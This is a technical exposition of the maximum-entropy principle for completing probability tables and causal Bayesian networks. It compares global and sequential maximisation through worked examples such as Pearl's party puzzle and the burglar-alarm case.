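The maximum-entropy distribution with a mean of 2.5 is (0.116, 0.268, 0.616), which corresponds to 2.3 ones, 5.4 twos and 12.3 threes in 20 spins. The two rows closest to it contain 73 per cent of the sequences, and in both rows the share of ones is within 0.05 of 0.116. With 200 spins and the same average, more than 99 per cent of the sequences have a share of ones within that range.

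This happens because the number of sequences of length N with frequencies f is roughly $2^{N H(f)}$, so when N is large, a small difference in entropy produces an enormous ratio between the numbers of sequences. For 1,000 rolls of the loaded die, sequences with the maximum-entropy frequencies outnumber those split evenly among 4, 5 and 6 by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. If the starting probabilities are unequal, the same calculation leads to the distribution that diverges least from them, so it also supports updating by minimising divergence.

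A missing entry in a table may concern one patient rather than a long series. In 1962, Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes a version of the argument that avoids repeated trials. In this version, someone divides the total probability into many small equal portions, throws them at random into boxes that represent the states, and starts again whenever the result violates the constraints. As the portions get smaller, the most probable result that satisfies the constraints approaches the maximum-entropy distribution.

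Both versions assume that all sequences, or all throws, are equally probable, which is the principle of indifference again, applied to sequences instead of states. Someone could equally well give each of the six rows in the table the same probability. The share of ones could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, and a longer series would not narrow that range. Treating all sequences as equally probable also makes it impossible to learn from experience. After 99 heads in a row, as many sequences continue with tails as with heads, so the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2.

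*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller, 1994) extended the argument to whole populations. In this paper, a world is a complete description of which individuals have which properties. The "random worlds" method treats all worlds of a given size as equally probable and discards those that conflict with the knowledge base. The degree of belief in a statement is the limiting fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true, as the population grows without bound.

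In their example, everyone with hepatitis has jaundice, about 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, about 25 per cent of all patients have blue eyes, and Eric is a child with jaundice. The method gives a probability of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis, 0.25 that he has blue eyes, and 0.2 that both are true. Eric's age makes no difference, because nothing in the knowledge base connects age with hepatitis.

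With k yes-or-no properties, individuals fall into 2ᵏ types, and the entropy of a world is the entropy of the proportions of individuals in each type. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* explains that vastly more worlds have entropy near the highest value the knowledge base allows than far from it. One can therefore often find the degree of belief by maximising entropy instead of counting worlds.

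But this works only for properties that concern one individual at a time. If the knowledge base includes a relation such as "was infected by", Grove and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy "has no role whatsoever". Even for purely logical knowledge bases that include such relations, the fraction of worlds may never converge, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it does. This restriction does not affect an ordinary diagnostic network, which describes the properties of one patient, but it would affect a model of how an infection spreads.

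### Consistency axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead wrote down conditions that any reasonable method of inference should satisfy, based on the idea that if a problem can be solved in two ways, both should give the same answer. Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, considers this approach their main contribution because it avoids defining an amount of information. In his view entropy "needs no interpretation", since we only need to know how to use it.

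Their four axioms are, in words:

- The method should give a single result.
- Relabelling the states, or changing the coordinates that describe them, should not affect the result.
- If the states fall into separate subsets, such as smokers and non-smokers, it should not matter whether one works within each subset or with all the states at once.
- If two systems are independent and the new information about each is separate, it should not matter whether one treats them separately or together.

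Shore and Johnson proved that any method that satisfies these axioms and works by minimising some function gives the same results as minimising Kullback-Leibler divergence (or maximising entropy, if the starting distribution is uniform). *Relative Entropy, Probabilistic Inference and AI* (2013) presents this result as a more fundamental justification than entropy's properties as a measure of information.

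*Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* questions the axiom about subsets, because learning how probable the subsets are may also tell us about the probabilities within them. For example, a doctor suspects smoking because she has heard a cough. But most of the later dispute has been about the axiom on independent systems.

The stroke survey, which had no figure linking sensory symptoms (6.3 per cent of the comparison group) to visual ones (4.7 per cent), can illustrate what that axiom does. Suppose that instead of entropy we maximise one of the family of measures

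$$U_q(p) = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}, \qquad q > 0.$$

These are equivalent to the Rényi entropies, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. As q approaches 1, the results approach those of ordinary entropy, and q = 2 gives the same results as 1 − Σp². For the two symptoms, the answers are:

| Value of q | P(both symptoms) | P(visual given sensory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 1 (ordinary entropy) | 0.3% | 4.7% |
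| 2 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 1/2, a sensory symptom makes a visual one four times as probable, and at q = 2, nobody has both. Only ordinary entropy leaves the symptoms independent, which the axiom seems to require because nothing in the knowledge base connects them.

Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that such proofs of uniqueness are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that maximising any Rényi entropy also satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, traced the gap to the axiom about independent systems. Shore and Johnson assumed that the joint distribution must be a product of the separate ones if the constraints contain no information about an interaction, but a lack of information about a correlation doesn't mean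 we know there is none.

A weaker axiom applies only when we already know that the systems are independent. We then compare only joint distributions of the form $u_i v_j$, and for these

$$\sum_{i,j}(u_i v_j)^q = \sum_i u_i^q \sum_j v_j^q.$$

The joint measure is therefore the product of the separate measures, and it is greatest when each of them is. For every q, treating the systems together gives the same answer as treating them separately, so the weaker axiom cannot single out ordinary entropy in this way.

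Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom but argue that q must have the same value everywhere. They reason that people with the same information should reach the same conclusions, so q can depend only on the system and not on the person. If two systems are independent, one on Earth and one in a distant galaxy, a joint calculation uses a single q, so it can agree with the separate calculations only if both systems have the same value. Any third system independent of the distant one must share that value too. They conclude that q = 1 from the success of statistical mechanics, which uses ordinary entropy.

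That last step relies on physical evidence as well as consistency. Evidence about systems in thermal equilibrium gives only weak support for a method of filling gaps in medical tables. In his 2007 paper, Caticha replaced the physical evidence with a version of the counting argument. For large numbers of identical independent systems, the laws of probability determine the answer, and only ordinary entropy reproduces it. This is a better argument, but the axioms then give a unique result only when combined with counting.

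Others defend the stronger axiom directly. *Reply to C. Tsallis' "Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms"* (2015) responds to the physicist Constantino Tsallis's objection that the axioms do not apply to many strongly correlated systems. It cites its authors' earlier result that some alternative entropies introduce biases into models. But *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) still recommends replacing Shannon's entropy for strongly correlated systems with a family of alternatives that includes Rényi's.

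The alternatives are hard to use for filling gaps because choosing q requires evidence about how the variables depend on each other. A modeller who has such evidence can add it to the knowledge base. Without it, the modeller has no reason to prefer 1.3 per cent or zero to 0.3 per cent in the stroke example. Independence may well be wrong there too, but a doctor can recognise and correct that assumption.

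In 1990, Jeffrey Paris and Alena Vencovská proved that only maximum entropy satisfies another set of conditions, which they regarded as common sense. The conditions apply to rules that take any set of linear constraints and return one distribution. One condition is that renaming the states should change nothing else. Another is that information about unrelated variables should not affect conclusions about the original ones. A third is that if the knowledge base gives only the probability of C and the probabilities of A and of B given C, then A and B should be independent given C.

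The principle about irrelevant information rules out averaging all the admissible distributions. Suppose we know only that A has a probability of at least 0.5. If A is the only variable, averaging over the values from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.75. If we add an unrelated yes-or-no variable B and average over all admissible joint distributions, the probability of A falls to 0.69. Every further variable lowers it again, whereas maximum entropy gives 0.5 each time. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* reports Paris's general results that maximum entropy passes this kind of test and averaging fails it.

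*Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris, 1998) later argued that a single principle is enough, though within what Paris called a "rather narrow context". None of this removes Uffink's objection, because the independence principle in the 1990 list explicitly makes the assumption Uffink thought too strong. People who already accept independence as the right default will find the theorem convincing, but others are unlikely to.

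### Protection against the worst case

A fourth argument treats the choice of a distribution as a decision with consequences. A forecaster announces probabilities q, and if state i occurs, the forecaster's loss is −log q_i. This logarithmic loss is large if the forecaster gave a low probability to what happened, and infinite if that probability was zero. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution satisfies the constraints, and wants to minimise the greatest possible expected loss.

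Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain why the best choice is the maximum-entropy distribution p*, a result they trace back to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. When the constraints are expected values, the proof is short. Since p* has the exponential form, the loss in state i is

$$-\ln p^*_i = \ln Z - \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(i).$$

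The expected value of the right-hand side depends only on the expected values of the functions $f_k$, which the constraints fix. The forecaster's expected loss is therefore the same for every admissible distribution, and equals the entropy of p*. For the loaded die, the expected loss is 1.97 bits whether the die always shows 5, shows 4 half the time and 6 the other half, or follows p*.

If the true distribution is p*, the expected loss from announcing any other forecast q is the entropy of p* plus the positive divergence D(p* ‖ q). Every other forecast therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss than p*. The result also holds for more general constraints, as long as the admissible distributions form a closed convex set.

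Much depends on the logarithmic score. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss function has its own generalised entropy, the smallest expected loss that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve. Under broad conditions, protecting oneself against the worst case means maximising that entropy and acting on the result. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero-one loss simply counts wrong guesses. For a die with an expected roll of 5, the three losses lead to three different distributions:

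| Loss | Generalised entropy | Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −Σ p log p | 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478 |
| Brier | 1 − Σp² | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Zero-one | 1 − (greatest p) | 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The last row is the die that seemed unjustified earlier, but it is the right one to plan for if someone only has to guess the next roll. Grünwald and Dawid say that logarithmic loss is clearly appropriate for data compression and certain kinds of gambling. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan has different losses, since missing a stroke is much worse than scanning a healthy patient, so by the same argument the doctor should maximise a different entropy.

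Total loss may also be the wrong thing to protect against, since part of it is unavoidable. Grünwald and Dawid note that in many statistical problems it is more natural to consider only the excess over what someone who knew the true distribution would lose. Under logarithmic scoring, this excess is the divergence of the true distribution from the forecast. Suppose again that A has a probability of at least 0.5. If A is certain, the maximum-entropy forecast of 0.5 has an excess loss of 1 bit. The excess for a forecast of 0.8 is never more than 0.32 bits, and no other forecast has a smaller maximum excess. So even a cautious forecaster who accepts the logarithmic score need not maximise entropy.

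Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise the maximum-entropy principle. They warn that all worst-case methods have problems, and that the conflicts other writers have found between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also arise in their own general theory.

*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) derives all three norms of objective Bayesianism, which philosophers usually defend separately, from minimising the worst-case expected loss. Objective Bayesians think that evidence strongly limits how confident a person may be, even when many distributions fit it. Under their norms, degrees of belief should be probabilities, should match the available evidence about physical probabilities, and should otherwise be sufficiently even-handed between the basic propositions that a person can express.

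This leads to a generalised entropy, so they need a further reason to choose standard entropy. They suggest language invariance, which requires that adding new propositions to the language not change beliefs about the old ones. Averaging failed this test above. The case for objective Bayesianism thus combines a consistency requirement with a worst-case argument, and someone who thinks caution is a matter of taste can still reject it.

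### The states and the constraints

All these arguments begin with a list of states and a set of constraints. None of them helps to draw up the list, although a different list can change the answer. The constraints also need a justification, since people usually have data rather than constraints. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that modellers normally set expected values equal to observed averages, although there are other ways to turn data into constraints, and argues that Jaynes's argument for the usual rule is unsatisfactory.

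Suppose someone rolls a die 20 times and the average is 5. A die whose expected roll is 4.7 or 5.3 could easily have produced that average, so it might be more reasonable to require only that the expected roll lies between those values. The entropy-maximising distribution then has an expected roll of 4.7, the end of the range closest to a fair die's 3.5, and the probability of a six is 0.40 instead of the 0.48 it would be if the expected roll had to be exactly 5.

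## Entropy maximisation over a whole causal network

The arrows of a causal network point from causes to effects. The simplest way to apply maximum entropy to a network, called global maximisation, ignores the direction of the arrows. The modeller writes every known table entry as a linear equation and maximises the entropy of the joint distribution of all the variables at once. In some networks, though not all, this changes what the model implies about the causes.

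### Trees

In a tree, one variable has no parents and every other variable has exactly one. Lukasiewicz proved in 2000 that if the tables of a tree are complete, global maximisation gives the distribution that the network defines, which is the product of its tables. In the network that Wen used, X is the only parent of Y and of Z. No table contains both Y and Z, but the maximum-entropy distribution makes them independent given X, as the arrows imply. The probability of all three is therefore the product of three table entries, 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028.

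One way to see why this works is to add up the entropy one variable at a time, with parents before children. The total is the sum of the average uncertainty that remains about each variable once the earlier ones are known, so

$$H(X_1,\ldots,X_n) = \sum_i H(X_i \text{ given } X_1,\ldots,X_{i-1}) \le \sum_i H(X_i \text{ given its parent}).$$

The inequality holds because knowing more variables can't increase the average uncertainty about another one. In a tree with complete tables, the right-hand side is fixed, because we can work down from the top variable and use the tables to calculate the joint distribution of each variable and its parent. The joint entropy reaches this value only if each variable is independent of the other earlier variables given its parent, as the network requires.

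The proof fails when C has two parents. The sum then includes the uncertainty about C given A and B, which depends on how often each combination of A and B occurs. The tables for A and B determine these frequencies only if A and B are independent, and the equations omit that assumption.

### Two causes of one effect

In the running example, each study gave C a probability of 0.7 with its cause and 0.3 without it. Each finding links C to one cause, and neither links A to B. By the theorem about the graph of constraints, global maximisation makes A and B independent given C. Since C and each cause occur half the time, each cause is present in 70 per cent of cases with C and 30 per cent of cases without it. Therefore

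$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.29,$$

although two independent causes would occur together with probability 0.25. The full solution is:

| Causes present | Probability if independent | Probability after global maximisation | P(C given these causes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.155 |

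The modeller began with independent causes, but they are now correlated, since a person with A has B with probability 0.58. The correlation lowers the entropy of the causes from 2 bits to 1.981, but it allows more uncertainty about C, and the total entropy is 2.763 bits. No distribution with independent causes that agrees with both studies has more than 2.734 bits.

The filled table doesn't fit the original network either. If the modeller copies its rows into a network with independent causes, P(C given A) is the average of 0.845 and 0.5, which is 0.672, but the study found 0.7. With independent causes and a first row of 0.845, the probability of C would have to be 0.555 for someone with a single cause and 0.045 for someone with neither. The filled table's probability for someone with neither cause is more than three times 0.045.

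The same solution would be correct in a different situation. Suppose C is a disease and A and B are two of its symptoms. The disease affects half of the patients, and each symptom occurs in 70 per cent of patients with the disease and 30 per cent of those without it. This network is a tree, so Lukasiewicz's theorem applies, and the symptoms should be correlated because they share a cause. Its tables impose the same linear equations as the two studies did. The two situations differ only in the direction of the arrows, which the calculation doesn't use.

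Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, reports a similar observation by Sun and colleagues about a continuous cause with a yes-or-no effect. If the modeller knows only the means, the variances and how strongly the two vary together, global maximisation makes the distribution of the cause a mixture of two bell curves, one for each value of the effect. Such a mixture would be natural if the yes-or-no variable were the cause, as sex is a cause of height, but a quantity has no reason to fall into two groups just because it influences something else.

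### The same failure with a complete table

This result also occurs when no rows are missing. Suppose A and B again each have probability 1/2, and C has probability 1 when both are present, 0 when neither is, and 1/2 when exactly one is. The network makes the causes independent, so they agree (both present or both absent) half the time.

The table rules out two of the eight states: both causes without C, and C without either cause. Giving each of the other six states a probability of 1/6 satisfies every equation, including P(A) = P(B) = 1/2. This is the global solution because equal probabilities have the greatest possible entropy. Its entropy is 2.585 bits, compared with 2.5 for the network's own distribution. The causes agree in only two of the six states, so they now agree with probability 1/3. The prediction P(C given A) also changes, from 3/4 to 2/3.

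A general formula shows when this happens. If the knowledge base contains P(A), P(B) and a complete table for C, then maximising entropy gives

$$P(a,b) = \alpha(a)\,\beta(b)\,2^{H(a,b)},$$

where H(a,b) is the entropy, in bits, of the row for that combination of causes. The factors α and β adjust the result to the known probabilities of A and B. A combination therefore gets extra probability if its effect is hard to predict. The causes stay independent only if the entropies of the rows for "both" and "neither" add up to the same number as those for "A only" and "B only". In the example the sums are 0 and 2 bits.

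The distortion can be much smaller in a realistic network. In Wen's medical example, metastatic cancer can cause a brain tumour and raised calcium in the blood, either of which can lead to a coma. A coma has probability 0.8 if at least one of the two conditions is present and 0.05 otherwise. Among patients with metastatic cancer, one condition has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the network implies that 16 per cent of these patients have both. Global maximisation would give 15.2 per cent. Wen's scheme avoids even this error, because the user specifies the network first and the program works outwards from its root, keeping the distribution already found for the parents.

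The distortion is worst when some rows have probabilities near 0 or 1 and others have probabilities near 0.5. A modeller can easily create such a table by entering 0.5 in the unstudied rows and leaving the well-known rows unchanged.

### A missing cause and a reliable daughter

Lukasiewicz proved that global maximisation still respects all the independencies of a tree whose tables are incomplete. However, he identified another problem that occurs even in these trees: the values maximisation gives for a cause can depend on what the modeller knows about its effects.

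In his alarm example, Holmes knows only u, the probability that his daughter phones when she hears the burglar alarm. With equal probabilities as the old values, the divergence D in the odds formula is ln 2 + u ln u + (1 − u) ln(1 − u). The odds of the alarm are exp(−D), which gives

$$P(\text{alarm}) = P(\text{alarm given burglary}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2u^u(1-u)^{1-u}}.$$

The formula is symmetrical about u = 0.5, so the probability of the alarm falls from 1/2 at that point to 1/3 both when the daughter always calls (u = 1) and when she never calls (u = 0).

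We can check the result at u = 1 by counting. Of the four combinations of alarm and call, the rule excludes an alarm without a call. Three equally probable combinations remain, and the alarm sounds in only one of them, because the daughter must call if it sounds but may or may not call if it is silent. Janzing points out that standard maximum entropy generally favours values of a cause that leave more options for the effect, which "suggests 'intentional behaviour'" on the part of the cause.

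Holmes might find his daughter a new phone, raising u from 0.5 to 1. Nobody would expect this to affect the alarm's wiring.

### Pearl's criticism and Hunter's remedy

Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, criticised maximum entropy for mishandling causal information of this kind. His example became known as Pearl's puzzle. Norman Dalkey invented it, but according to Hunter (1989), in *Causality and maximum entropy updating*, Pearl was the first to use it against maximum entropy. Three people, A, B and C, are invited to a party, and at the start all eight combinations of guests seem equally probable. A and B decide independently. C phones the host first and stays at home if A and B are both coming.

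C's rule excludes only the combination in which all three guests come. If the other seven are equally probable, A comes with probability 3/7, although it was 1/2 before anyone mentioned C's phone call. A and B are also no longer independent, because B comes with probability 1/3 if A comes and 1/2 if A does not. A and B therefore seem to be avoiding each other, although this dependence comes only from C's wish to avoid the pair.

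Hunter, who defended maximum entropy, had argued in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* that it is a theory of how beliefs should change. In the puzzle, however, learning about C changes beliefs that it should not affect. He thought an ordinary conditional probability was a poor way to express a causal statement. "P(C given A and B) = 0" describes which events occur together, whereas "If A and B both came, C would stay at home" describes how C would respond, and can be true even on an evening when A is ill. Hunter proposed assigning probabilities to statements of this second form, which philosophers call counterfactuals.

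Doing so requires a larger set of states. Hunter interpreted counterfactuals with rankings of all the original states. Three yes-or-no variables have eight states, which can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Janzing describes the idea more simply, as a distribution over functions. Each function specifies the value C would take for each of the four combinations of A and B, so there are 16 functions. Pairing each function with each combination that A and B might actually take gives 64 states.

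C's rule excludes the same half of the functions whatever A and B do, so each combination of A and B keeps 8 of the 32 remaining states. If these states are equally probable, A and B still come independently with probability 1/2 each, and C comes with probability 3/8. The original calculation counted only C's actual behaviour, so the combination in which A and B both come had fewer states than the others. This calculation also counts C's responses to combinations that don't occur, which gives every combination the same number of states.

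According to Lukasiewicz's summary, Hunter showed that for one effect with any number of yes-or-no causes, updating on such counterfactuals creates no new dependence among the causes. Hunter also remarked that holding the distribution of the causes fixed while fitting the table sometimes gives the same result. Lukasiewicz later developed this idea into sequential maximisation.

The remedy depends on a starting distribution in which C's responses are independent of what A and B do. That assumption can be false. For instance, bad weather might keep A at home and also make C less willing to go out in any circumstances. Independence is usually a sensible default for a network that includes all the important common causes, but it comes from causal knowledge, not from entropy.

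### Was the knowledge base incomplete?

Defenders of maximum entropy reply that the answer ignores causal information because the modeller left it out. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* accepts Hunter's conclusion that the method can deal with causes if the modeller represents them suitably, and reports that a related representation also works for the random-worlds method. *Understanding the Constraints in Maximum Entropy Methods for Modeling and Inference* (2023) goes further and attributes the causal criticism to a misunderstanding of how to specify constraints. On this view, a properly formulated maximum-entropy model respects causation and the paradoxes disappear.

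The two-cause example supports this reply. The modeller knew that A and B were independent and had probability 1/2 each, so P(A and B) = 0.25. Including this linear equation would have prevented the correlation. The complete table with six possible states has the same solution.

But independence constraints do not always supply the missing information. In the alarm example, the global solution already satisfies every independence in the network, so adding them as constraints would leave the probability of the alarm at 1/3 when u = 1. In Pearl's puzzle, requiring A and B to be independent removes their correlation but lowers each one's probability of coming only from 0.429 to 0.427. Someone who knows that C's phone call has no influence on A would want A's probability to be 0.5.

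In these two cases, the knowledge base lacks the information that learning how an effect responds to its causes is no evidence about the causes themselves. Modellers can supply this by using counterfactuals or by working out the probabilities of the causes before those of the effect. The reply is therefore correct, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Pearl, since a list of probability statements is not enough to fill in a causal network sensibly, even when they are all true.

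### Facts and mechanisms

Sometimes the global answer is the right one. Janzing illustrates this with a ball that rolls through channels connecting three openings at the top to three at the bottom. Top opening 1 leads to bottom openings 2 and 3, while top openings 2 and 3 both lead to bottom opening 1, so there are four possible paths. Someone who knows that the ball enters at the top will give each top opening a probability of 1/3 and then divide the probability equally wherever a channel branches. Someone who knows that it enters at the bottom will start with the bottom openings instead.

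| Path (top opening, bottom opening) | Ball enters at the top | Direction unknown | Ball enters at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3, 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The middle column is the global solution, and it is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which way the ball rolls. But if the ball enters at the top, it gives opening 1 a probability of 1/2, as if having two ways out made the ball more likely to go through that opening.

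Janzing also distinguishes between knowing a mechanism and knowing a fact about one particular outcome. Suppose a neighbour knows what happened at Holmes's house today and tells him only that the combination of an alarm and no call did not occur. If Holmes began with equal probabilities for all four combinations of alarm and call, he should now give the alarm a probability of 1/3, because it sounds in only one of the three remaining combinations. If Holmes learns instead that his daughter always calls when she hears the alarm, this also gives an alarm without a call zero probability, but he has learned about a mechanism, so the probability of the alarm should stay at 1/2.

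It isn't always obvious which kind of information a constraint expresses. Janzing argues that a simple constraint that excludes nearly all possible outcomes is unlikely to hold by chance, so it is good evidence of a mechanism. If all the particles of a gas are in one part of a container, for example, there is probably a wall. This argument is informal, but modellers rarely need it for a conditional probability table, because the table normally describes how an effect behaves over many cases, not what happened in one of them.

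### Causal and descriptive knowledge

*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) connects the problem with Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing why. One can infer that the planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle, but this doesn't explain why they are near, because they don't twinkle as a result of being near. Aristotle called any valid deduction a syllogism, and reserved "demonstration" for those that proceed from causes to effects. Eelink and colleagues compare ordinary entropy maximisation to a syllogism, and maximisation along the causal order to a demonstration.

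The difference matters when someone intends to act. In one of their examples, clouds always bring rain, a sensor turns on a sprinkler whenever there are no clouds, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is cloudy, so it is raining and the road is wet. But switching the sprinkler off on a sunny day leaves the road dry. The joint distribution is enough to make the inference, but predicting the effect of switching the sprinkler off requires knowing which way the arrows point.

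A doctor who uses the global solution to the two-cause example could make this kind of mistake. In that solution, B has a probability of 0.42 when A is absent, compared with 0.5 overall. If the doctor treats this correlation as a causal effect, removing A will seem to offer some protection against B, although neither influences the other. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) describes a corresponding problem with data. It combines results from experiments that each changed only some of the variables, and points out that maximum entropy without causal structure could not use such results.

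Eelink and colleagues partly assume their conclusion. They take it as given that the effects of an intervention spread only from causes to effects, which all but rules out reasoning that ignores this direction. They explain why a causal network needs a causal form of maximisation, but their argument provides no evidence that the values it selects are accurate.

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* adds a principle proposed by the philosopher Jon Williamson, that considering further unobserved effects should not change existing beliefs. Modellers can therefore test a method for filling gaps by adding an unobserved effect and checking whether the probabilities of its causes change. Global maximisation fails this test on the complete table above, where adding C reduces the probability that A and B agree from 1/2 to 1/3. It also fails in the alarm example, where adding a daughter who always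 calls when the alarm sounds reduces the probability of the alarm from 1/2 to 1/3.

The same work gives an example in which reading a rule causally changes more than the probabilities of causes. When the doorbell rings, Anna and Kilian will each answer if the other does not. A modeller might write this as two weighted statements, "if Anna doesn't answer, Kilian does" and "if Kilian doesn't answer, Anna does", in the exponential form that maximum entropy produces. With the example's weights, both answer with probability 4/13, because this outcome satisfies both statements. On the causal reading, each person answers only because the other does not, so exactly one of them answers, with probability 1/2 each.

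## Filling in one probability table at a time

Lukasiewicz introduced sequential maximisation in 2000. Hunter had proposed holding the causes fixed, and Lukasiewicz extended this idea to whole networks. Jon Williamson published much the same idea a year later, and *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* credits him with maximising entropy "greedily along the causal order".

### The algorithm

The modeller lists the variables in an order that puts every cause before its effects, and then works down the list:

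1. Maximise the entropy of the first variable, using only the statements about that variable.
2. Add the next variable and maximise the entropy of all the variables so far. Use the statements about the new variable given its parents, and require the joint distribution of the earlier variables to stay exactly as it was.
3. Repeat the second step until no variables remain.

Without the requirement in the second step, each maximisation would change the results of the earlier ones. Lukasiewicz compares the order of the variables to time, because at each variable we can no longer change the probabilities of anything in the past, and nothing in the future influences us.

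In the burglary example, the sequential method first gives the burglary a probability of 1/2, and then gives the alarm a probability of 1/2 whether or not there is a burglary. It handles the daughter's call last, which has the known probability u if the alarm sounds and 1/2 if it doesn't. The probability of the alarm is therefore 1/2 for every value of u.

Janzing describes an equally short solution to Pearl's puzzle about the party. A and B each come with probability 1/2, independently. C stays at home if both are coming and otherwise comes with probability 1/2, so the overall probability that C comes is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. This is the same answer as with counterfactuals, but without the need for 64 states.

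Janzing also considers a chain of yes-or-no variables in which each variable can be "on" only if the one before it is on. With three variables there are four outcomes: none is on, only the first is on, the first two are on, or all three are on. Global maximisation gives each outcome a probability of 1/4, so the first variable is on with probability 3/4. With nine variables this would be 9/10, even though the added variables are all effects of the first. Under the sequential method, the first variable is on with probability 1/2 however long the chain is. For three variables the outcomes then have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, with an entropy of 1.75 bits instead of 2. Janzing sees this lower entropy as an advantage, because knowing the direction of causation should reduce our uncertainty.

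### One small problem for each row

Lukasiewicz proved that the sequential method recovers the distribution of any complete Bayesian network, including those with common effects, where global maximisation can fail. He also proved that when the modeller knows only some entries, or only ranges for them, the method reduces to a separate maximisation for each row of each table.

Both results follow from adding up entropy one variable at a time, as in the argument about trees. If e stands for a combination of values of the earlier variables, then

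$$H(X_1,\ldots,X_i) = H(X_1,\ldots,X_{i-1}) + \sum_e P(e)\,H(X_i \text{ given } e).$$

When the method reaches $X_i$, the first term on the right and all the weights P(e) are already fixed, so the only thing left to increase is the entropy of $X_i$ given each combination. Some combinations have the same values for the parents of $X_i$ and differ only in other variables. The statements apply to these combinations in the same way, and mixing distributions increases entropy, so the maximum gives them all the same row. This makes $X_i$ independent of the other earlier variables given its parents, as the network requires. The quantity to maximise is then a weighted sum with one term per row, and if every statement concerns a single row, the method can maximise each term separately.

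If the modeller knows nothing about a row, the solution makes all its entries equal. If the modeller knows some entries, the others share the remaining probability equally. For example, if a variable has four values and one has probability 0.4, the other three each get 0.2. If the modeller knows ranges for the entries, every entry takes a common value unless its range forces it higher or lower.

An example from Lukasiewicz shows how this works. X is a cause of Y, and Y is a cause of Z. (These letters replace his.) Some of the rows are:

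| Row | Known ranges | Filled-in values |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2–0.7, 0.3–0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Y given x₁ | 0.3–0.4, 0.6–0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Z given y₁ | 0.7–0.9, 0–0.3, 0–0.3 | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Z given y₂ | 0.6–0.8, 0.1–0.3, 0.1–0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

In the last two rows, the first value of Z must have a probability well above 1/3, so the most even choice is to give it the lowest probability in its range.

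The calculation takes little computing. A row with d entries needs a maximisation over d unknowns with 2d + 1 linear constraints, and Lukasiewicz notes that existing programs such as SPIRIT and PIT could do it. The 125-row table in the company example needs 125 very small maximisations instead of one large one.

But a moderate choice in each row doesn't always produce a moderate answer. In the example, the filled-in tables give the first value of Z a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 when X has its first value. The known ranges allow anything from 0.63 to 0.84. This answer is almost at the bottom because the errors in both rows for Z go in the same direction. If the first value of Z is a dangerous outcome, the model's estimate of the danger will probably be too low.

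Treating the rows separately also means that a probability given for one row has no effect on the others. In the company example, an expert might give a probability of 0.80 that the firm is efficient when morale is at level three, and 0.90 when it is at level five, with the other factors unchanged. If she skips level four, the sequential method fills in 0.5, where most readers would expect about 0.85. The method can take the neighbouring rows into account only if the modeller adds a statement about how they are related, for example that the probability of efficiency never falls as morale rises. Because such a statement covers several rows, the modeller can no longer fill in each one separately.

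### Statements that cover several rows

The two-cause example has this form, because each figure from the studies is an average of two rows. If t is the probability of C when both causes are present, the rows consistent with the studies are t, 1.4 − t, 1.4 − t and t − 0.8.

The sequential method deals with A and B first and keeps them independent. It then maximises the average entropy of the four rows. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

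$$\ln\frac{1-t}{t} - 2\ln\frac{t-0.4}{1.4-t} + \ln\frac{1.8-t}{t-0.8} = 0,$$

and t = 0.9 is the solution. The average entropy is then 0.734 bits, compared with 0.666 bits at either end of the range.

| Causes present | P(C) | Odds of C | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| A only | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |

These rows match both studies. For example, P(C given A) is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. The global solution had 0.845 in the first row and 0.155 in the last.

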